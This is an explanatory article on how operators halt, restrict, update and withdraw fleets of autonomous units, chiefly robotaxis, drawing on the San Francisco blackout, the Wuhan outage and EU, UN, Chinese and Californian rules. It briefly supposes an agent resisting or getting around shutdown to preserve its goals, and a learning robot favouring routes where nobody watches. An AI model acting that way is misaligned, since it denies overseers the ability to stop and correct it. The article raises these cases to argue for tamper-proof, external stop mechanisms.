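# Halting, recalling and updating whole fleets of autonomous units

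## Fleets of autonomous units and the commands that act on all of them

A fleet of autonomous units is a group of machines or software agents that run the same or closely related software under one operator or manufacturer. Each unit acts without a person directing each action. Robotaxis, delivery drones and warehouse robots all work in fleets. The company behind a fleet can usually reach every unit through a network, so it can stop them all, narrow the area in which they run, or replace their software. Most field evidence on how well such commands work comes from robotaxis, because they run on public roads among bystanders and regulators require reports when something goes wrong.

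### The parts of a robotaxi service

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, sells rides in cars with no human driver. Each car is one unit. Onboard software called the Waymo Driver steers, brakes and chooses the path in real time. The car also communicates with a backend, meaning the operator's central servers and remote staff. The operator is the company that runs the service day to day, and the manufacturer is the company responsible for the vehicle and its driving system. Often one company is both. Under the California Code of Regulations, anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology is a manufacturer, so the term includes a firm that installs its system in another company's cars.

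Waymo's remote agents answer questions from its cars but do not drive them. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car sends an agent a question about which lane is closed. The agent can look through the exterior cameras, rewind the footage and study a 3D rendering of what the software has detected. The agent then answers or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path. The onboard software stays in control throughout and can reject the proposal.

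Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described their arrangements for remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Nearly all of them let remote staff advise a vehicle but not drive it. Tesla is an exception, because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this and cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

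In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio of one agent to about 43 cars works only while few cars need help at once.

When a car stops and cannot go on, a field crew drives out to it. Waymo promises on a help page that its Roadside Assistance team will reach riders within a few minutes and take them to their destination. Remote staff have few ways to move a stopped car themselves. Waymo's letter to Markey mentions a tool that a specially trained agent could use to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of the letter nobody had used it outside training.

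Fleet sizes change by the month. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed sources relayed by Reuters (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). Baidu, the Chinese internet company, ran more than 1,000 robotaxis in April 2026, mostly in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. The figure for Tesla covers only Texas, where the state's public register listed 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 Waymo vehicles on 11 November 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). A month earlier, Tesla had declared only 739. The register lists the vehicles that a company is allowed to run without a driver, and some may never have carried a passenger.

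### Where a unit may run, and how it comes to rest

A unit's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. When a unit cannot continue safely, perhaps because a sensor has failed or the road ahead lies outside that domain, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025) gives the example of a driverless truck that police direct off the freeway. If the detour lies outside the truck's domain, the truck may need to go to a minimal risk condition instead of following it.

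How a vehicle should stop depends on the type of vehicle and what went wrong. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, contrasts two cases. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with damage to its forward lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, might do best to halt on the spot.

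SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2022) reads the standard's minimal risk condition as basically wherever a vehicle stops "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued." The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum safety requirement. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as level 4, the level at which the system must reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith would put it at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. The same concern applies to whole fleets, because a command that stops a hundred cars in live lanes also creates a hundred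 obstacles.

### Four means of control

An operator can change what its fleet is doing by halting the units, restricting where they run, replacing their software, or withdrawing them. Each measure generally takes longer to carry out and to undo than the one before it.

| Means | Who can order it | What it needs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Operator; person at the scene; a rule in the unit's own software | A network link, if the order comes from a distance; working brakes and steering | When the unit resumes or a crew retrieves it |
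| Restriction | Operator; regulator; local emergency officials | A link that carries the new limits; units able to leave the closed area | When whoever imposed it lifts it |
| Software replacement | Manufacturer, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | A known fix; a link; a unit that can start up and install it | When a later version supersedes it |
| Withdrawal | Operator; regulator, through the permit | Authority over the service; a way to get the units off the road | When the operator or regulator readmits the fleet |

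The fastest halts start inside the unit. Waymo built its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a remote agent confirms the crash, and to look for a safe stopping place if they lose the link to remote staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition with no connection at all. Remote commands depend on more conditions. Tesla's cars check the connection quality and the health of their own systems before they accept one, so the backend may be unable to move a car that has broken down.

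People at the scene vary in how much control they have over an autonomous vehicle. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reported on a rider whose car kept driving in circles while customer service could do little to stop it. Police officers can sometimes get in and drive, as one did in Austin in 2026 when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A halt command would not have helped there, because the ambulance crew needed the car to move. California now requires manufacturers to give first responders access to a manual override and to respond to their calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

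A restriction keeps part of the service running. In 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami but kept serving ordinary streets, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. It also paused service in Atlanta after a car stopped in flood water, which halted all its cars there but only reduced the area served by the fleet as a whole. An operator that knows where a problem occurs can impose a restriction first and work out the remedy later. Waymo was still working on its software for construction zones and flooded roads when it paused freeway rides. Restrictions can also limit the number of vehicles instead of where they drive, as when Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available because its remote staff have too much to do.

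The California DMV may limit a fleet's size, locations and speed, or the weather in which it runs, when public safety requires it. Local emergency officials may close an area electronically, and a manufacturer then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its vehicles out. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, these emergency provisions start on 1 July 2026. The manufacturer has to relay the message to its cars, so a car without a link will still be in the area when the two minutes are up, as will one that cannot drive.

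New software can remove the cause of a problem if engineers have found it. The manufacturer writes, tests and sends out the new version, and each unit has to be able to start up, receive it and install it. Passengers and police officers have no part in this. A regulator can press for a remedy but depends on the manufacturer to write the code. In the United States, a safety defect triggers a formal recall even when the whole remedy is a download.

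A regulator or operator can withdraw a fleet without diagnosing a fault. California DMV regulations prohibit deploying an autonomous vehicle on the state's public roads without an approved deployment permit, so suspending the permit takes a fleet out of service whether or not its software is faulty. An operator can also withdraw its fleet by calling its cars in. In both cases the cars still have to return to base, and a crew must retrieve those that cannot drive themselves. The order of the four measures is therefore only approximate. A regulator can sign a suspension in an afternoon, but getting the permit back takes longer.

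### One decision, every unit

Human taxi drivers make different mistakes, and retraining one doesn't change the others, but cars that run the same software tend to respond alike to the same conditions. Waymo's recall of May 2026 covered about 3,800 cars. Only some of them had driven into flooded roads, but the rest had the same defect. Another recall, over construction zones, covered 3,900 cars, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. Each recall covered nearly all of the company's fleet of around 4,000.

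This property makes correction easy, because what engineers learn from one car in one flood can protect thousands of others before they reach a flooded street. It also removes the protection that variety gives. The remote agent's wrong information about the school bus affected one car, but an equally wrong line in a software release would go out to all of them.

The units also share a backend, which can fail them even when the driving software has no defect. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 set off more requests for confirmation than Waymo's remote staff could promptly answer, and some cars stood in traffic as a result. In Wuhan in 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped after what police described only as a "system malfunction". Adding cars to a fleet does not reduce these risks. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars on one software release, a release, whether good or bad, will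 reach five times as many cars as it would have in October 2026.

### Obeying a stop and learning from it

Whether a unit stops when commanded depends on its communications link, its physical condition, its software and who is entitled to give the order. If a unit learns from its own experience, being stopped may also change what it does afterwards.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for every parcel it delivers, and staff halt it whenever it cuts across a busy yard. The robot may learn to go around the yard, which might suit the staff. It may also learn to favour routes where nobody is watching, because it completes more deliveries there. It could obey every stop and still develop habits nobody wanted. A robot that misses a stop because its link has dropped, however, may have learned nothing from earlier stops.

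The robotaxi record is relevant to whether autonomous units obey commands. Where driving software changes only when the manufacturer issues a new release, stopping a vehicle on the road does not change that software. Stops and requests for help can still affect later behaviour through the engineers. Aurora, for example, told Markey that it reviews recordings of remote assistance sessions to improve its product. But engineers make those changes and can decide which sessions to learn from, whereas a unit that adjusts itself after every run has no one making that selection. The evidence about such units comes from mathematical theory and simulated agents, not from vehicles on the road.

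## How a remote stop command halts a unit

A remote stop command goes through eight steps before a unit stands still. Someone decides to stop the unit, and someone with authority approves. The backend writes and sends a message. The unit receives the message, checks that it came from the operator, weighs it against its other current tasks, and stops. It then reports back. The details differ between operators, but a failure at any step can leave a unit running, and the operator may not find out at once.

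### From the decision to the standstill

Suppose an operator's 3,000 robotaxis misread a type of temporary traffic light. The operator can't decide to halt them until someone notices the pattern. A remote agent who helps a single car sees only an isolated problem, so someone has to compare many such reports to find the fault in the fleet. If nobody does, the operator learns of the fault when the police call or a video spreads. It can only measure the delay afterwards, from the first report to the halt order.

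The command must then be authorised. One agent should be able to stop a single car without a second approval, because seconds matter and a mistake does limited damage. A command to all 3,000 needs more care, because if one person can send it, a slip or a stolen password can block a city's streets. Requiring a second person's approval reduces that risk but can delay the stop if that person is asleep. The unapproved request appears on the operator's own screens, so the operator can catch the delay if someone is watching the queue. California sets licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, and the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* applies the requirements for remote operations to both test vehicles and cars in commercial service.

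The message has to name the units it is for, the kind of stop, the time of issue and an expiry time. Without an expiry time, a car parked in an underground garage could receive the order an hour late and halt after the operator had lifted it. An out-of-date address list is worse, because cars that joined the fleet after it was compiled neither receive the order nor report a failure. The operator can catch this only by comparing the list with a separate record of the cars in service.

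The message then travels over a mobile network to cars that may be in tunnels, garages or streets with poor coverage. A command that reaches 99% of 3,000 units leaves 30 running. A second attempt would reach nearly all of the 30 if each miss were pure chance, but a car with a failed modem will miss that one too, so repetition helps mainly with brief gaps in coverage. The only sign of a miss at the backend is that no receipt comes back.

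If cars obeyed any message saying "stop", anyone who could imitate the backend could halt the fleet. Cars therefore usually check each order for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, requires protection from unauthorised access and refers to the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation for the details. The signature check can also make a car reject a genuine order, if a certificate has expired or a clock is wrong. If the fault lies in the backend, every car rejects the order. A backend fault is easy to spot when the cars report rejections, because hundreds of reports arrive together.

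Even a genuine order may arrive when the car is halfway across a railway crossing or braking for a cyclist. The onboard software then has to rank the order against what the car is already doing, which engineers call arbitration. Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may ask the driving system to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the minimal risk condition, but may not drive the car. Passengers must have a way to make the same request. The driving system keeps control of steering and braking throughout, so a remote stop is in effect a request. The software may have frozen, or it may never find a moment that meets its criteria for a safe stop. In either case the backend shows the order as received but not started, and operators need a limit on how long they will let that last.

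The EU regulation requires the car to carry out the manoeuvre by slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The car must aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. A car with a severe fault may brake harder. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must allow for what still works. The car must also warn its passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights. Remote staff can follow the stop through the car's speed, position and cameras while the car stays connected.

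Last, the car has to report that it has reached its minimal risk condition and will stay there. Reporting zero speed is not enough, since a car waiting at a red light also has zero speed. If 2,970 cars in a fleet of 3,000 receive the order and 1% of their replies get lost, the operator hears nothing from about 60 cars. About half of those have stopped, and the rest never received the order and are still driving. The operator can't tell which are which from the backend and has to work it out from last known positions, calls from the public and visits by field crews.

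The EU regulation requires each car to record the remote operator's input, the start of the manoeuvre and when the car reached the minimal risk condition. Each entry carries the position, the software version and a time accurate to one second. Investigators can use these records to find out which step failed, but they are of little use to an operator who is looking for 30 moving cars that evening and has no link to them.

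### Stopping on silence

A unit that misses a stop command keeps operating. To prevent this, engineers can have the backend send a short periodic signal, called a heartbeat, and program the unit to halt if no signal arrives within a set time, called the timeout. The dead man's handle on a train works similarly, applying the brakes when the driver lets go. The drawback is that a broken link stops units that had no other reason to stop.

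A shorter timeout reduces how far a unit travels after losing contact but causes more false alarms. A car at 18 metres a second, about 65 kilometres an hour, covers 90 metres during a 5-second timeout before its fallback starts. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 4.5 seconds and about 40 metres, so the car stops about 130 metres from where it last received a message from the backend. A 1-second timeout would cut that distance to just under 60 metres.

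Short gaps in a mobile connection are far more common than long ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each car loses its link for more than 1 second ten times a day, and for more than 5 seconds once every ten days. In a fleet of 3,000, stopping each car after 1 second without a link would cause 30,000 stops a day, while waiting 5 seconds would cause 300. Even 300 needless stops a day is a lot, because each one in traffic could cause a rear-end collision.

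The right timeout depends on what the link is for. A car that drives itself and uses the link only for advice can have a long timeout, because losing the link for half a minute on an open road does little harm. A car that a person is steering from an office needs a very short one. Tesla limits such driving to 10 miles per hour, but even at that speed a car travels about 4.5 metres for every second it has no driver. An operator can also build the response in stages. The car might first slow down and stop accepting new passengers, then look for a place to pull over, and stop in its lane only if it finds none.

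Links often fail together, although the calculation so far treats each loss as a separate event. When a backend or a mobile network goes down, thousands of timeouts start within about a second of each other. Baidu's cars in Wuhan lost contact with the backend in March 2026 and stopped where they were, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技). A longer timeout would have helped only if the link had come back before the timeout expired.

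Stop commands and heartbeats work better together. If a command fails to reach 30 cars, those cars probably are not receiving the heartbeat either, and a working timeout will halt them some seconds later. Once the timeout has passed and the cars have had time to pull over, the operator can assume that each of the 60 silent cars has stopped unless its own computer has failed. The remaining problem is a car that still receives the heartbeat but does not act on the command, perhaps because it rejected the signature. The backend can handle many such cases by withholding the heartbeat from every car that has not confirmed its stop.

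An attacker needs the operator's secret key to forge a signed stop command, but can halt a unit that stops when it loses contact just by jamming its radio. A short timeout makes the jamming attack easier, which is another reason not to choose the shortest one available.

### Where the unit comes to rest

A stop command also has to settle where the unit ends up. Some of the choices let it keep moving for a while.

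| End state | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | The unit can no longer steer or sense reliably | Blocks traffic; a following vehicle may hit it |
| Pull over | The unit can still see and steer | Needs a free space, and time to reach it |
| Finish the trip | The problem does not affect driving | The unit runs on with the problem unsolved |
| Return to base | The operator wants the fleet off the road without urgency | A long drive, and many units arrive together |
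| Hover | A drone expects the link to return soon | Drains the battery |
| Land | A drone has too little battery, or has lost its position | The ground below may be unsuitable |

The best choice depends on the reason for the stop. In the example of the misread traffic lights, pulling over at once makes more sense than returning to base, which would send every car through dozens of junctions with the fault that prompted the order. If the only problem is a lost link to remote advice, the car still drives as well as before and can reasonably take its passenger to the door. An operator who sends a stop command can include the choice in it. But a unit that stops because it has lost the signal can't determine the cause, so the operator has to choose one default in advance for a dead modem, a citywide outage and an attack.

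Stopping in lane is the simplest option to engineer, and it is the one that Smith and others object to. In a related change to the UN's regulation on automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in two rows of an annex table. The newer term is arguably more accurate, because a car standing in a live lane may be safer than one driving with a broken sensor, but its risk is hardly minimal.

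Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may ask a stopped car to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 kilometres an hour, using whatever functions it has left. That is nearly twice the speed of the tool Waymo described to Markey. The operator must also be able to open powered doors remotely, so that passengers don't have to wait inside for a crew. Before the car resumes its trip, the system's own checks or a human operator must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

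### A drone that loses its link

A car can stop and wait for hours, but a drone with rotors uses its battery even when it hovers. It has to land before the battery runs out, whether or not it has received instructions.

How much a drone can do alone depends on where its navigation software runs. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs either on the aircraft or in a control centre that sends commands over the link. If the software is on the ground, losing the link cuts off both navigation and supervision, so the drone needs at least a simple onboard procedure to land safely.

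A delivery drone that loses its signal 3 kilometres from base, for example, follows a procedure its operator loaded before take-off. After 2 seconds without a signal, it hovers, because most gaps are short. After 20 seconds, it climbs to a preset height that clears the buildings on its way, where it may also regain the signal. It then flies a fixed route back and lands. If the battery will not last that far, it diverts to the nearest of several landing sites the operator chose in advance. It descends on the spot only when it has no better option, such as when it cannot determine its position.

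At 15 metres a second the flight back takes 200 seconds, so at that point on its route the drone must have that much flying time in reserve, plus time to hover, climb and land. The fixed route may be longer than the direct one, but it lets the remote pilot and other airspace users predict where the drone will go while nobody can send it commands.

The drone may also have less information than usual about nearby aircraft. In the system that Conrad and colleagues study, the navigation software combines data from the drone's sensors with traffic data from the network. If the link to the control centre fails, the drone may have only its sensors. Its onboard detect-and-avoid system, which takes over briefly to prevent a collision, should stay active during the return, even if this means leaving the fixed route for a moment.

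If the control centre fails, every drone in the fleet begins its return within seconds of the others. A landing pad that takes one drone a minute would need an hour and a half to land 90 of them, and the last arrivals would run out of battery in the air. Operators need to assign different heights and landing sites before take-off, because they can't do it once the link is lost.

### Keeping the stop outside the software it stops

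On many factory machines, the red emergency button cuts the power through its own circuit, so it works even when the control computer has frozen. If the button relied on that computer, the fault that made someone press it could also prevent it from working.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors, applies the same reasoning to software agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Interruptibility, the eighth of ten principles in its companion report on agents, requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Developers should build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's "reasoning loop", as a privilege of the underlying system, partly because a capable agent might resist or get around a shutdown to preserve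 its goals. The companion report also cites a recommendation from Singapore's media and technology regulator that kill switches for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, run in a separate layer that the agent cannot reach.

A remote stop should not depend on the software it is meant to stop, because in a robotaxi even an ordinary crash of that software could make the stop fail. But this principle is harder to apply to a vehicle than to a software process. Killing a process usually leaves nothing worse than a half-finished task, while killing the driving software of a car at 18 metres a second leaves over a tonne of metal moving with nobody steering. A good stop needs cameras, maps and steering, which the car uses through the same software that the operator wants to stop.

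A plausible compromise has two layers. The operator first sends the driving software a command to pull over. If the car doesn't begin to do so within a few seconds, a small separate controller applies the brakes and keeps the car in its lane. This controller has very few functions, so it is easier to test thoroughly, but when it has to act, the car stops in a worse place than if it had pulled over.

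The companion report also calls for graduated intervention, with responses between carrying on and shutting down. It cites a "containment ladder" from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework. The lower rungs limit how often an agent may use its tools and cut it off from sensitive resources, and the top rung is a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Whoever deploys the agent sets the thresholds in proportion to how serious the anomaly is. A fleet operator could build a similar ladder from lower speeds, a smaller service area, an order to pull over and finally a stop in lane. Acting early on weak evidence would then be less disruptive. An operator whose only option is a full stop will tend to wait for strong evidence, and by then more cars may have made the same mistake.

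Bengio and colleagues also want operators to be able to reverse an agent's effects. Google Cloud, for example, has called for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for the reversal. The idea suits databases and file systems better than streets, because no command can undo a collision or an ambulance's delay. An operator can clear an obstruction by moving the car, and on a public road it shares that work with the police and tow crews.

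The companion report draws on governance frameworks and companies' accounts of their own practice. The agreement among these sources is good evidence that engineers consider an outside stop sound design, but it doesn't show how often such stops work. The report also excludes agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, even though they are the most likely to resist a shutdown.

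### Rules in force and rules in draft

The EU and California have rules on remote stops in force. The UN and China have only drafts.

The EU regulation took effect in 2022, and the Commission has since amended it. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, and a manufacturer should check the original figures, such as the deceleration limit, against it. The 2022 text covers automated parking and vehicles that operate in predefined areas or on predefined routes. It lists connectivity problems among the critical scenarios, and the driving system must handle every such scenario that its makers could reasonably foresee. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that remote staff will always be reachable.

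The UN regulation is not yet binding. The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July then put the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries that belong to the underlying treaty, which have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, but it will not bind the countries that objected.

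Under the draft, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their tests are credible and monitor their vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026). According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on these duties and a documented safety case than on fixed pass/fail tests. A manufacturer would then presumably have to justify its own timeout with evidence instead of meeting a number in the regulation. This allows a sensible timeout for each kind of vehicle, but it also means that two fleets on the same street could react quite differently to the same network failure.

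China's draft deals with lost links more directly. 凤凰网科技 reports that the draft for approval of a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving was completed on 16 June 2026. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own onboard means and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The cars in Wuhan also acted on their own when they stopped in the road, so the standard will change little unless the authorities rule that stopping there is not a "reasonable" strategy. China's delegate told a UN working group in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the UN's work and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

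California's rules are in force and focus on emergencies. Digital Policy Alert confirms that the two-minute rule for closed areas has applied since 1 July 2026. No other cars may enter a closed area until the incident is over. According to the California DMV, a company whose cars enter or stay there may have its permit restricted or temporarily suspended. Companies must also report vehicle immobilisations, so the regulator will be able to count how often cars get stuck instead of relying on news reports.

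LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, an amended text of the bill behind the emergency provisions, requires a two-way voice device in every car so that officials nearby can talk to a remote operator. Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary site, points out that such design requirements may intrude on the federal road safety agency's authority, in which case federal law could override them.

The emergency rules also conflict with the usual advice to stop when in doubt, because firefighters who close a street want the cars to leave it. A large fire or earthquake may close streets and bring down the mobile network in the same hour, so an operator that programs its cars to stop when they lose contact has to consider where they are likely to be when the network fails.

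## What happens when a whole fleet stops at once

Waymo robotaxis blocked junctions across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and about 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, though neither operator had ordered a halt.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation run by the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction until someone answers.

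Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at noon and its cars had no notable problems with them for several hours, according to its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state (Waymo, 2026). City records suggest that some trouble began earlier. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, a Waymo was blocking traffic and they had to spend time moving it, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back, but only because its own depots had lost power. An hour later it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to the newspaper's report in Mass Transit (2026).

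Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm. At 5:14 dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28, then again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, at 5:32, firefighters went to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city twice told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a fire crew. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold at 5:53. By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same street.

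Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, almost six hours after the first signals went dark and an hour after the surge in requests. It announced the suspension a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025). Passengers already on board continued their trips where possible. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, later told city supervisors the company had not cancelled those trips because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which proved too optimistic.

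The suspension did not clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 pm. At 8:24 Mawakana texted Lurie that all the locations he had reported had been clear since before 7, and that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base. Residents kept filing complaints until just after 10 pm, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Some of those complaints may describe cars that had already moved. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

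### What the San Francisco figures count

Waymo, the city and the press published very different numbers for that day, mainly because they counted different things. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the largest, reporting that the cars successfully drove through more than 7,000 dark signals. This is probably a count of crossings, so a car that drove through ten dark signals would add ten to the total.

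Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events" there, an average of about 1.9 per car. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A Waymo spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stalled more than once. The filing doesn't include the number of different cars that stalled. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but that is almost twice the number of cars that were in the area.

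The count of stalls is an imperfect measure of disruption. It includes cars that were stuck behind other traffic, leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and doesn't show how long each stall lasted. If every stall had lasted only the two-minute minimum, they would total 53 hours, or an average of about five cars stalled at a time over the 11 hours. The number in the early evening must have been much higher, since Mission Local describes groups of up to five stalled Waymos at different corners of the city.

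According to Waymo, more than 96% of the stalls ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 by that percentage, although some of these cars were already parked out of the way. SFMTA rounded the figure to "as many as 64". SFCTA wrote of "at least 63" retrievals, which presents the maximum as a minimum unless the authority had a separate count.

Press reports of "hundreds" of cars refer to the fleet Waymo operated in San Francisco. Fortune, which used the word this way, added that nobody knew how many of those cars were on the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the fleet at about 1,000.

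The city recorded 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a vehicle belonging to Muni, the city's public transport system, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

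Outsiders could not make even these comparisons at first. At a hearing on 9 January, a lawyer for Waymo told the judge that the number of stopped vehicles was confidential, according to CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). Waymo voluntarily released the number three weeks later but still claimed that similar data would be confidential in future.

### How a queue for remote help stops a fleet

A simple model with invented numbers shows how suddenly a surge in requests can overwhelm a small remote team. An operator has 800 cars and 20 remote staff. Each request takes 30 seconds to answer, and a car stands still from when it sends a request until it receives the answer.

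On an ordinary day each of the 800 cars asks for help once an hour. At 30 seconds each, these requests take 400 minutes of work, so about 7 of the 20 staff are busy at any moment and a car rarely has to wait. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every 3 minutes of driving, or 20 times per hour of driving. The staff can answer at most 2,400 requests an hour, 120 each, which keeps only 120 cars moving. The other 680 stand still, with 20 being helped and 660 waiting in the queue.

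| Driving time between requests | Staff busy | Cars standing still | Wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7 | 7 | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 13 | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 400 | 9.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 20 | 600 | 14.5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 680 | 16.5 minutes |

The operator gets little warning before a backlog forms. When requests double, six more staff are busy, but passengers notice nothing. The team reaches its limit when each car needs help about every 20 minutes, three times as often as usual, and beyond that the queue grows quickly. Something similar may explain why Waymo saw no notable problems for most of the afternoon but had a backlog soon after 5 pm.

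Even doubling the team to 40 would keep only 240 cars moving and leave 560 standing. Removing the queue entirely would take about 114 staff. The operator could instead reduce the number of cars on the road to about 140, which 20 staff can support if each car needs help every 3 minutes. But cars also need help on the way home. If all 800 are 15 minutes' drive from their depots and each needs about five answers to get there, the 20 staff have 4,000 requests to handle, which takes an hour and 40 minutes. Pulling over nearby takes fewer answers. Requests from cars heading home could be one reason why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

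Slow answers have the same effect as too few staff. A Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the blackout's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. If a poor connection stretched each request in the model from 30 seconds to a minute, only 60 cars could keep moving. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention connectivity, so it is unclear how much the network failure mattered.

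The model also leaves out effects that would make a real stoppage worse. Stalled cars cause congestion, which can lead other cars to request help. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that is stuck behind another and still can't move until someone frees the car ahead.

Nobody outside the companies has the real figures needed for such a model. Markey (2026) complained in a letter to the US road safety regulator that the seven companies he questioned had refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, sees the blackout as a reason to regulate how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

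### What Waymo changed

Waymo designed its confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

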